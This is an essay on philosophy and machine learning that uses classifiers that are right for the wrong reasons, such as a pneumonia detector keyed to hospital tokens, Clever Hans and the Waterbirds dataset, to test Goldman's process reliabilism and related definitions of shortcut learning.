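# Models that are right for the wrong reasons, and what they show about reliabilism

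## Reliabilism, Clever Hans and the argument between them

Reliabilism is a family of theories in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. According to its best-known version, process reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that tends to yield true beliefs. The believer does not have to understand the process, or even know that it is reliable.

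Some machine-learning models are a problem for reliabilism. They usually answer correctly, but their answers depend on something incidental, such as a marker that one hospital puts on its X-rays or the grass that usually surrounds a cow. When the marker or the grass is missing, the answers are wrong. A person who trusts such a model while it still performs well seems to meet the reliabilist's condition, but it is hard to call that person's beliefs justified. Perhaps justification requires some insight into how the model works, or perhaps the model only needed better testing.

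### Justification and knowledge

Someone who correctly guesses that a coin has landed heads has a true belief but does not know how the coin landed. On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief, and the guess lacks justification. Philosophers disagree about what justification is, but they broadly expect a justified belief to be more likely to be true than an unjustified one. On most accounts, a justified belief can still be false.

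In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, Smith has very good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones owns no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified, but it is true only by luck, so he does not know it. A belief taken from a model's output might likewise be justified without being knowledge.

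### Goldman's definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* traces process reliabilism to Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman wanted to state the conditions for justification without using closely related terms such as "has good grounds", because those terms need the same explanation. He found counterexamples to several older proposals. In one, Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth. He could not have been wrong in believing it, because it could not have been false. But his belief is not justified, because he reached it by muddled reasoning.

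Goldman thought the older proposals failed because they ignored what had caused the belief. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization leave a belief unjustified, while perception, memory and good reasoning justify it. He proposed that the two groups differ in how often they lead to error. Roughly, a process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Justification then comes in degrees. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses one far off, because distant glimpses produce false beliefs more often.

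Goldman acknowledged that he left several things open. He did not say how reliable a process must be, only that it need not be perfect. A process's "tendency" to yield truths might mean how often it actually does so in the long run, or how often it would do so across realistic situations that may never arise. He thought the ordinary concept of justification leaves open which is meant, because people assume that the two rates roughly agree. They can differ greatly for a model that depends on a hospital's marker. He also took a process to be a type, since a single event has no success rate. But any event belongs to many types, and epistemologists call the difficulty of saying which type has to be reliable the generality problem.

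Reliabilism needs a further clause for beliefs that rest on other beliefs. Good reasoning from false premises can lead to false conclusions through no fault of the reasoning, so Goldman required only that such a process be conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of its output beliefs are true when its input beliefs are true. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" on a screen and concludes that her patient has pneumonia reasons in this way. She perceives the reading in the ordinary way, and her inference from the reading to the diagnosis is conditionally reliable if a large enough share of such readings are correct.

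Goldman made one more amendment, which bears directly on models with known faults. In his example, Jones's parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him that his memories of being seven are almost all false. The story is made up and the memories are genuine, but Jones doesn't know that and keeps believing his memories anyway. Goldman judged these beliefs unjustified despite their reliable source, because Jones disregards evidence that he has. The revised theory therefore also requires that no other reliable process available to the believer would have led him to give up the belief if he had used it. Goldman mainly had in mind recalling and weighing evidence the believer already has. He did not require believers to investigate how their own memory works.

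### Why accuracy looks like reliability

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a set of categories, such as chest X-rays that show pneumonia and those that do not. The correct category for an input is its label. Developers usually split their labelled examples at random into a training set, which the program uses to derive its rule, and a test set, which they hold back to test the rule on new examples. Test accuracy is the share of correct outputs on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

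Accuracy can make a model look better than it is when one category is common. If nine patients in ten are healthy, a program that calls everybody healthy is right 90 percent of the time. Medical studies therefore often report the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, while guessing or calling everybody healthy gives 0.5.

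Many of these classifiers are opaque, meaning that nobody can work out the rule a classifier follows from the millions of numbers that make it up. Process reliabilism is attractive to people who have to use them anyway. It is hard to say how reliable human eyesight is, but anyone with labelled data can count a classifier's mistakes. If a user believes every output, the share of those beliefs that are true is the model's accuracy on the cases she meets. The view can be called pure reliabilism when it is applied to model outputs without requiring the user to understand how the model works. Explanationism is the opposing view that justified belief in a model's output also requires some understanding of how the model reaches it.

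The phrase "on the cases she meets" raises a difficulty, because test accuracy is measured on other cases. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, and a model that scores well on test data from the old source may do worse after such a shift. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia well in scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions. The classifier was meant to use signs of disease in the lung, which were the target feature. The token was a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label in the available data but stops doing so when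 conditions change.

A program can score well by using only a shortcut. Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 scans, 800 of them from patients with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia. A program that detects only the hospital's token, and answers "pneumonia" for A and "healthy" for B, gets 1,700 of the 2,000 scans right, an accuracy of 85 percent. Its AUC over the pooled scans is also about 0.85. Within either hospital the AUC is exactly 0.5, because every patient there gets the same score. If hospital A then opens a clinic that uses the same token, and one patient in ten there has pneumonia, the program will be wrong about nine patients in ten.

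### The horse that could not count

In 1904, a horse named Hans misled much of Berlin with his record of correct answers. Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had spent four years teaching Hans, who answered questions by tapping with his right forefoot. When asked for the sum of two-fifths and one-half, Hans tapped nine times and then ten, for nine-tenths. He also seemed to read German, know the calendar and pick out the discordant note in a chord. Von Osten charged no admission. Observers were most impressed that Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made a deliberate trick hard to believe.

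In September a commission of thirteen men examined the case. They included the psychologist Carl Stumpf, the director of the zoo, and the circus manager Paul Busch, who knew the trade secrets of animal training. While von Osten asked his questions, different members watched different parts of his body. They found no intentional signals and ruled out any familiar kind of unintentional signal. Their report recommended further investigation, but many people took it as a finding that the horse could think.

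The further investigation ran from 13 October to 29 November 1904, and its experiments fill much of *Clever Hans* (1911), by Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst. The main idea was to compare trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which no person present did. For numerals, the experimenters held up cards so that only the horse could see them. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that tiredness or sulking could not explain the horse's failures.

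| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans could not read, add or count. He was getting something from the questioner, and the next step was to find out through which sense. Pfungst fitted large blinders and sorted 102 trials by whether the horse had managed to see the questioner. Hans was right in 89 percent of the 56 trials in which he saw him and in 6 percent of the 35 in which he did not; in the other 11 trials, where Pfungst could not be sure, 18 percent of the answers were correct. (In Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* the figures of 89 and 6 percent appear as a comparison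 between questioners who knew the answer and questioners who did not. They belong to the blinder trials.)

In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, Hans strained to look round them, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not decide whether he had seen the questioner. Hans answered 72 percent of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight. By that count, Hans was right about half the time without seeing anyone, and several observers concluded that he did not need visual signs.

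Pfungst found the signs by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner bent his head and trunk very slightly forward to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Two observers with stopwatches timed the jerk and the horse's response. The jerk nearly always came first for Pfungst and another regular questioner, the explorer Schillings, but the timings were less clear for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. Pfungst got the decisive evidence by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until the twentieth tap, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of three and four but did not move until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14.

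None of this required dishonesty. Pfungst got correct answers from the horse before he noticed that his own head moved. Later, in the laboratory, he played the horse's part, tapping with his hand while 25 people in turn concentrated on a number. All but two made the same kind of involuntary movement.

Geirhos and colleagues list the "Clever Hans effect" among the names under which researchers have discussed shortcuts in machine learning. The comparison is a good one, but Hans gave correct answers only when someone present already knew them, so he was no use to anyone who needed a source of arithmetic. The hospital's token is on the scan whether or not the doctor knows the diagnosis. As long as the token correlates with the disease, she can learn something true from a classifier that responds to it, which makes the classifier a harder case for reliabilism than Hans.

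### The challenge and four replies

The case against pure reliabilism can be set out in five steps.

1. The model is highly accurate.
2. If pure reliabilism is true, then belief in the outputs of a highly accurate model is justified.
3. The model responds to a feature that has no stable link to the label.
4. Belief in the outputs of such a model is not justified.
5. Therefore pure reliabilism is false.

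A reliabilist can deny that the model was ever reliable. Step 1 reports a score on scans from particular hospitals, and step 2 treats that score as a tendency to produce truths. If the tendency has to extend to realistic situations the developers did not sample, such as a scan from a hospital across town, a model can score highly without having it. On this reply, step 2 is false, the belief never met pure reliabilism's standard, and the error was in the measurement.

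One could also reject step 4 and say that the belief is justified but is not knowledge. Goldman expected some justified true beliefs to fall short of knowledge for the kind of reason Gettier had found. The doctor would then be in Smith's position, with good grounds for a belief that is true by luck, and the luck would be what feels wrong about her case. Epistemologists have tried to define this kind of luck with conditions called safety and sensitivity.

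Another way to reject step 4 is to tie justification to a time and place, so that beliefs formed while the correlation holds are justified and beliefs formed after it breaks are not. Goldman discussed a related case, in which a benevolent demon makes wishes come true and wishful thinking is therefore reliable. He considered accepting that wishful thinking would justify belief in such a world, but he was not sure of this. He also considered counting only environments that nobody has manipulated, and judging a process by how reliable it is in the actual world.

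The remaining reply is to accept the whole argument and conclude that justification needs more than reliability. Philosophers had already reached that conclusion from cases that don't involve classifiers. Laurence BonJour imagined a person with a reliable power of clairvoyance, and no evidence for or against its existence, who finds herself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. Keith Lehrer's Mr. Truetemp has an accurate thermometer implanted in his head without his knowledge, and true beliefs about the temperature keep occurring to him. Both seem to believe blindly, though some reliabilists are willing to call such beliefs justified. Explanationists say that a justified belief based on a model's output also requires some grasp of how the model reaches that output. The extra requirement could be weaker than that. Under Goldman's own amendment, a doctor is in the same position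 as Jones if she has read that the model fails at other hospitals and ignores this when she relies on it for a patient at one of them, even if nobody knows why it fails.

### Being reliable and being known to be reliable

Process reliabilists hold that the reliability of the process that produced a belief is what justifies it, whether or not anyone has checked that the process is reliable. Goldman said that a person can have a justified belief without knowing that it is justified. For example, someone may correctly remember a fact years after forgetting the good evidence that first led her to accept it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the stock example of a chicken-sexer, who can tell male chicks from female ones with great success but has no idea how she does it.

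The doctor's inability to tell whether the model responds to lungs or to tokens does not by itself show that her belief is unjustified. That conclusion needs a further premise, that the believer must be able to recognize what makes her belief a good one, and reliabilists deny it. It is equally easy to err in the other direction by inferring a justified belief from high test accuracy, which is only evidence of reliability. If all the evidence comes from hospitals where the token goes with the disease, more scans from the same hospitals will make the accuracy estimate more precise without revealing the model's dependence on the token. Similarly, the thousands of spectators who watched Hans mostly saw the same test repeated, with a questioner who knew the answer standing in plain view.

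Pfungst and his colleagues showed that Hans could not calculate by testing him with questioners who did not know the answer. For this they had to suspect that the questioner mattered, but they did not need to know about head movements. Stumpf had at first suspected a faint nasal whisper, and the same test would have exposed that just as well. The head movements also explained failures that had nothing to do with arithmetic: Hans got worse towards evening, failed when a canvas hung between him and von Osten, and never answered correctly from more than four and a half metres away.

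## How a classifier comes to rely on a shortcut

A developer who trains a classifier supplies examples and labels but does not specify which feature the classifier should use. The usual procedure does not distinguish a sign of disease from a mark that merely accompanies the disease. A classifier can therefore rely on a shortcut even when the developer has followed standard practice.

### Training on one hospital's scans

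Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, to lower its average error on the training examples. With n examples, the quantity to lower is

average loss = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n) / n,

where the loss on an example is a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. At each step, the training program calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the average, and then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The formula has no term for which feature the model uses, so any feature that predicts the label can help.

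Suppose that half the patients scanned at hospital A have pneumonia. Radiographers there put a marker on the scans of patients who look seriously ill, and the marker matches the diagnosis in 95 percent of cases. A sign in the lung matches the diagnosis in 85 percent. At hospital B, 10 percent of patients have pneumonia, and radiographers put the marker on every scan. The lung sign still matches the diagnosis in 85 percent of cases.

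| Rule | Accuracy at A | AUC at A | Accuracy at B | AUC at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" if the marker is present | 95% | 0.95 | 10% | 0.5 |
| "Pneumonia" if the lung sign is present | 85% | 0.85 | 85% | 0.85 |
| "Healthy" for everybody | 50% | 0.5 | 90% | 0.5 |

At B the marker rule calls everybody ill, so it is right only about the one patient in ten who is. The lung rule scores 85 percent at both hospitals. That is less than a program would score at B by calling everybody healthy, but the lung rule still separates ill patients from healthy ones, as its AUC shows. (The AUC figures assume that each feature is equally accurate for ill and healthy patients.)

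A real model can use both features. If their errors are also independent, a patient at A whose scan has the marker but not the lung sign has pneumonia with probability

0.95 × 0.15 / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85) = 0.77.

At A, even a model that makes the best possible use of both features gives the same answers as the marker rule, because the lung sign never outweighs the marker. The lung sign changes only the model's confidence. At B, a patient with the marker but no lung sign has about a 2 percent chance of pneumonia, but a model trained at A would estimate 77 percent.

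Learning the marker also weakens the training signal for learning anything else. Most classifiers use a loss called cross-entropy, under which the training signal from each scan is proportional to the gap between the label (1 or 0) and the probability the model gives to pneumonia. A model that starts by answering 0.5 for every scan has a gap of 0.5 on each one. Once it has learned the marker and answers with 95 percent confidence, the gap is 0.05 on the 95 scans in a hundred where the marker matches the label and 0.95 on the other five, an average of 0.095. The training signal for learning the lung sign is then about a fifth of what it was. Geirhos and colleagues likewise say that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

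A network can learn the easier feature first, as Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) observed in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. They used Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, and the network had to classify each digit as below five or not, with colour as the shortcut. It learned colour rapidly at the start of training and came to rely mainly on the digit only later. When the researchers added random noise to the images, the network relied more on colour, although the noise carried no information about the answer, perhaps because the noise blurred the digits' outlines more than their overall colour. The network relied less on colour when it processed fewer examples between parameter updates. Developers often choose that number for speed or memory, so they can change how much a model relies on a shortcut without intending to.

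*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports that models sometimes learn a shortcut that is no easier to learn than the relevant feature, so ease of learning is not the whole explanation. The survey also cites noise as a factor. If the relevant feature is noisier than the shortcut, as the lung sign is at hospital A, the shortcut is the better predictor in the available data.

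### Why a test from the same source does not help

A developer who tests both rules on held-back scans from hospital A will prefer the marker rule. Pathak, Gupta and Jain point out in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* that a random split gives the test set the same biases as the training set.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to classify them by location. At least three rules would have worked on the first test: going by shape, going by location, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on images from the same source can reveal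 that a model has only memorized its training examples, but not which of these three rules it has learned. The shortcut also depended on the type of network, since a convolutional network, which applies the same operations to every part of an image, could not have taken it.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to sort messages from internet newsgroups on atheism and Christianity. The first learned from the original messages, which contained giveaways such as header information and authors' names. The researchers removed many of these by hand before training the second. On held-out messages, the first classifier scored 94.0 percent and the second 88.6 percent. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, with 819 pages on each side, the first scored 57.3 percent, not far above guessing, and the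 second 69.0 percent, so choosing by accuracy on the held-out messages would have meant choosing the worse classifier.

Adding training data from another source can change which rule is most accurate. In the two-hospital example, once more than one training scan in 16 comes from B, the most accurate rule for the pooled scans is to answer "pneumonia" only when the marker and the lung sign are both present. This rule scores 90 percent at A and 85 percent at B. But it still depends on the marker, so it would call every patient healthy at a third hospital that doesn't use markers.

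### Three definitions of a shortcut

Researchers agree more on examples of shortcuts than on how to define them. Li and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field still had no unified formal definition.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Whether a rule fits this definition is easy to check once somebody has chosen the different data, but almost any rule fails on some data. The lung rule, for example, would fail on scans too blurred to show the lung sign. Geirhos and colleagues therefore ask for tests with a well-defined intended solution, while accepting that people decide what is intended.

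Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, define shortcut features by causes instead, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Two variables should be statistically associated if an "open" path joins them, such as a chain of causes or a shared cause that the analysis has not held fixed. A feature is a shortcut feature if at least one open path joins it to the label in the training setting but is missing in the settings where people will use the model. A hospital's watermark on an X-ray is a shortcut feature for detecting Covid-19. Lung opacity is not, because the infection should affect the lungs whichever hospital takes the X-ray. The number of ribs is merely irrelevant, and a model trained on enough data will not rely on it.

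On this account, a shortcut can be an effect of the disease. At hospital A, pneumonia makes patients look ill and radiographers respond by adding the marker, so the disease causes the marker much as it causes the lung sign. The marker is a shortcut because radiographers at hospital B behave differently. Li and colleagues summarize the causal definition as covering "non-causal" correlations, which leaves out cases like this one. Bellamy and colleagues also allow for shortcuts that share a cause with the label, or affect it, in only one setting. They admit that the definition is informal, since they do not say how much a path may change and still count as conserved.

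Steinmann and colleagues define spurious correlations relative to the task. Some input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, even if it is perfect. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its output on a spurious correlation. Some of these correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the pictures of waterbirds. If the task were to classify habitats instead of birds, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the spurious one.

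The definitions classify the marker differently if people use the model only at hospital A and the radiographers there never change their habits. Under the causal definition from Bellamy and colleagues, the marker is then not a shortcut feature, because its link with pneumonia holds wherever people use the model. Under the task-based definition from Steinmann and colleagues, it still is, because a pneumonia detector is supposed to use the lungs. The definition from Geirhos and colleagues can't be applied until somebody picks a test. A reliabilist can readily accept the causal definition, which covers only features whose link with the label changes in the settings where people use the model. The task-based definition also covers features that may never lead to extra errors, and a reliabilist would need a separate argument to count those against a belief's justification.

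Bellamy and colleagues conclude that only causal knowledge can distinguish shortcut features from other predictive ones, so developers should work out where people will use the model and remove the shortcuts before training, for example by cropping out watermarks. "Only" is too strong, because a few hundred labelled scans from hospital B would expose the marker rule without any causal theory. But nobody can test at every hospital, and somebody who knows how radiographers use markers will know where to look. This is knowledge about hospitals, which a developer could have without any insight into the model's parameters. Even with this knowledge, developers can't crop out every shortcut. Scanners from different manufacturers leave slightly different traces in an X-ray, invisible to the human eye, and a model can use them as a shortcut if the manufacturers' machines serve different kinds of patient.

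*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, a survey of work on clinical prediction models, simplifies the causal definition by counting as a shortcut any predictor that is associated with the outcome and specific to a site. This version is easier to apply, but it misses a marker whose meaning changes over time at a single hospital. Li and colleagues give a mathematical definition in which a core feature sorts the inputs exactly as the label does. They prove that if such a feature exists, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut feature relative to it. The lung sign would not be a core feature by this standard, since it is wrong in 15 percent of cases. The definition also gives little help in picking out the models that are right for the wrong reasons, because under it every imperfect classifier has a shortcut.

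### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

A model can have high average accuracy and still usually fail on a particular group of cases. To study this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, so that waterbirds usually appeared on water and landbirds on land. The network had to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so a model that got all 56 wrong would lose little more than one percentage point of accuracy on the training set.

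The researchers measured accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of bird and background and reported the lowest figure, called worst-group accuracy. They used ResNet-50, then a standard image network. After ordinary training, it classified all the training images correctly. On test images its average accuracy was 97.3 percent, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0 percent. The gap was wider on a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognize blond hair and few of the blond people were men. Average accuracy was 94.8 percent and worst-group accuracy was 41.1 percent. The gap was smaller on a language task.

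The researchers also stopped some training runs early. The Waterbirds network then had an average accuracy of 93.8 percent and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7 percent, close to what a rule based only on the background would produce. Its accuracy on the worst group of training images was also only about 7 percent. Full training raised accuracy on that group to 100 percent for training images but only to 60 percent for new ones. The network had apparently memorized many of the exceptions, but it must also have learned something about birds, because a rule that used only the background would get nearly all the new images in that group wrong.

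Sagawa and colleagues tried to correct this by changing what training minimizes. Their method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), lowers the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

worst-group loss = the largest of the average losses of groups 1 to m.

Training to reduce the worst group's loss did not help reliably at first. A network that fits every training image perfectly has almost no loss in any group, which leaves the method little to improve. Worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1 percent on the celebrity faces, though it rose from 60.0 to 76.9 percent on Waterbirds. The method worked much better when the researchers also prevented a perfect fit, either by penalizing large parameters or by stopping training early.

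| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, full length | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The average accuracies in the table are within about four points of one another, while the worst-group accuracies range from 6.7 to 86.0 percent, so the averages alone give almost no sign of what changed. Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, so someone must already suspect that the classifier relies on the background and record the background of each image.

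Later work has qualified these results. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that the dataset labels three landbird species as waterbirds, so some answers counted as errors in the original figures may have been correct. When the same paper changed the mix of species within the rare groups, most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy, although the backgrounds were no more misleading than before. A model that performs well on the groups its developers considered may still fail when something changes within one of those groups.

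### Models that tie on the test set

At hospital A the marker is the better predictor. If it agreed with the diagnosis in only 85 percent of cases there, the marker rule and the lung rule would be equally accurate at A, and no number of scans from A would show which would do better at B. Which rule a model learned might depend on its random starting parameters or on the order in which it saw the scans. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term underspecification for this problem, in which a training procedure can yield many models that have equal test accuracy but behave differently in use.

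Ribeiro and colleagues had already produced such models artificially. They added ten meaningless features to a dataset. Each feature appeared in 10 percent of the examples of one class and 20 percent of the other, but in the final test data it appeared in 10 percent of both classes and so did not help predict the class. They repeatedly trained pairs of classifiers until they found pairs whose accuracies differed by less than 0.1 percentage points on data like the training data, but by at least 5 points on the final test. Because they searched for such pairs, the experiment shows that these models exist but not how often a developer would get one by chance.

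Training can favour a shortcut even when a robust model could do as well as any other on data from the same source. *Causally motivated shortcut removal using auxiliary labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) studies cases in which ordinary training produces a model that uses an "easy-to-represent but unstable" association instead. Its method discourages specific shortcuts by using additional labels that developers typically have during training. Like group DRO, the method requires somebody to identify the shortcut first.

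### The husky and the wolf

If test accuracy cannot expose a shortcut, people might notice it by looking at how a model reaches its answers. The best-known experiment on this, also in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used a deliberately bad classifier. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

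Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course each saw ten images with the classifier's labels. Eight labels were right, but the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same images with explanations marking the parts each label depended on, and answered the questions again.

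| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped students notice the snow, but it is less clear that they improved the students' judgement of classifiers in general, because no student saw explanations of a good classifier. Students who became warier of every classifier would have given the same answers. Snow is also an easy shortcut to recognize in a picture, unlike the trace of a particular scanner. The paper's newsgroup experiment is better evidence on whether explanations help people judge classifiers. People without expertise in machine learning compared explanations of the two classifiers side by side and were good at choosing the one that did better on new web pages.

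Later studies found that explanations have mixed effects on trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding an explanation did not raise people's stated trust in any condition, and it lowered their trust in the most accurate classifier. Yet people accepted more of that classifier's answers when it came with a faithful explanation. People's stated trust, which the husky experiment recorded, can therefore differ from how they act. In *CX-ToM* (2021), a study with 120 subjects, maps highlighting the important regions of an image were no better at producing justified trust than showing people the right answers without explanation.

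Explanationists can say that the students needed to see how the classifier worked before they could judge it. Reliabilists can answer with Goldman's amendment. A student who learns that the classifier depends on snow has evidence that it will misclassify huskies in snow, and should stop trusting it for that reason. The explanation matters here because it shows that the classifier is unreliable, which a test on huskies in snow would also have shown.

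### Shortcuts inherited from a foundation model

The models described so far learned their shortcuts from labelled examples. Many developers now begin with a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on a broad collection of data, often without labels for any particular task. The network turns each image into a list of numbers summarizing its content. A hospital can train a small classifier on these summaries with far fewer scans than it would need to train a model from scratch, but the classifier may also pick up any shortcut in the summaries.

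Kauffmann and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The models they examined included PubMedCLIP, a medical version of the widely used image model CLIP. They analysed pairs of images with BiLRP, which estimates how parts of the two images combine to make a model treat them as similar. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account from the researchers' own institute, BIFOLD, reports that PubMedCLIP typically represented two similar lung X-rays as similar, but largely because of text written on both rather than the lungs. PubMedCLIP had inherited this reliance on text from CLIP, and common benchmarks did not detect it.

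If a hospital builds a pneumonia classifier on PubMedCLIP and the text on its scans correlates with the diagnosis, PubMedCLIP's summaries of the scans will make that correlation easy to learn. If the text does not correlate with the diagnosis, it will not help the classifier, and summaries dominated by text may have left out details of the lung that the classifier needs. The hospital could detect reliance on text by testing the classifier on scans with different text or none, but missing lung details would appear as ordinary poor accuracy.

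The researchers found a different shortcut in models that detect anomalies, such as faulty parts on a production line. These models learn what normal items look like and flag items that look different. Popular versions relied heavily on very fine image detail unrelated to the faults. Adding noise to the images could make such a model malfunction, but so could reducing it, which could lead the model to rate every item as normal. A factory that installed a better camera might therefore stop catching faulty parts. In some cases the researchers could remove such a flaw from the foundation model.

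BIFOLD calls CLIP and similar models a single point of failure because so many other systems depend on them. This dependence also makes it less useful to check one classifier's output against another's. If both are built on CLIP, the same text on a scan can cause errors in both.

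## Which process has to be reliable

A reliabilist can meet the challenge by denying that a model that relies on a shortcut was ever reliable. Whether that is true depends on which process produced the user's belief and which cases count towards that process's success rate. A study of chest X-rays from three American hospital systems illustrates how much the choice of cases can matter.

### One network, several scores

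For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of providers in Indiana. Geirhos and colleagues' example of the hospital's metal token comes from this study. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of scans were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at the NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana. The researchers trained one network on NIH scans, one on Mount Sinai scans and one on both, then tested all three on held-back scans from those hospitals and on the Indiana scans.

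| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both, pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at a single hospital did worse at the other large hospital than at their own. They also scored slightly lower in Indiana, but the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those differences could be due to chance.

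The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled scans, but within each hospital it did about as well as the network trained there alone. The pooled score is higher because many of the patient pairs used to calculate it compare a Mount Sinai patient with an NIH patient, and the Mount Sinai patient is much more likely to have pneumonia. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUC of 0.861. In Indiana the jointly trained network scored only 0.815, though that was the best result of the three networks. It was therefore a moderately good detector everywhere, and the pooled score overstated how good it was.

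The researchers also trained a separate network to identify the hospital system from the X-ray. It was correct for 99.95 percent of NIH scans, 99.98 percent of Mount Sinai scans and 95.6 percent of Indiana scans. The tokens helped but weren't necessary. In a sample of 100 NIH scans, an average of about 36 of the 49 image regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95 percent certainty.

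A network trained to detect pneumonia might still ignore these clues. To test this, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two large hospitals. In every set, 5 percent of the patients had pneumonia, but the rate at each hospital varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both, pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
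| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on pooled scans as the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, which is strong evidence that it used the hospital to make its predictions. Its scores on the Indiana scans fell at the same time, though the margins of error there are wide and overlap.

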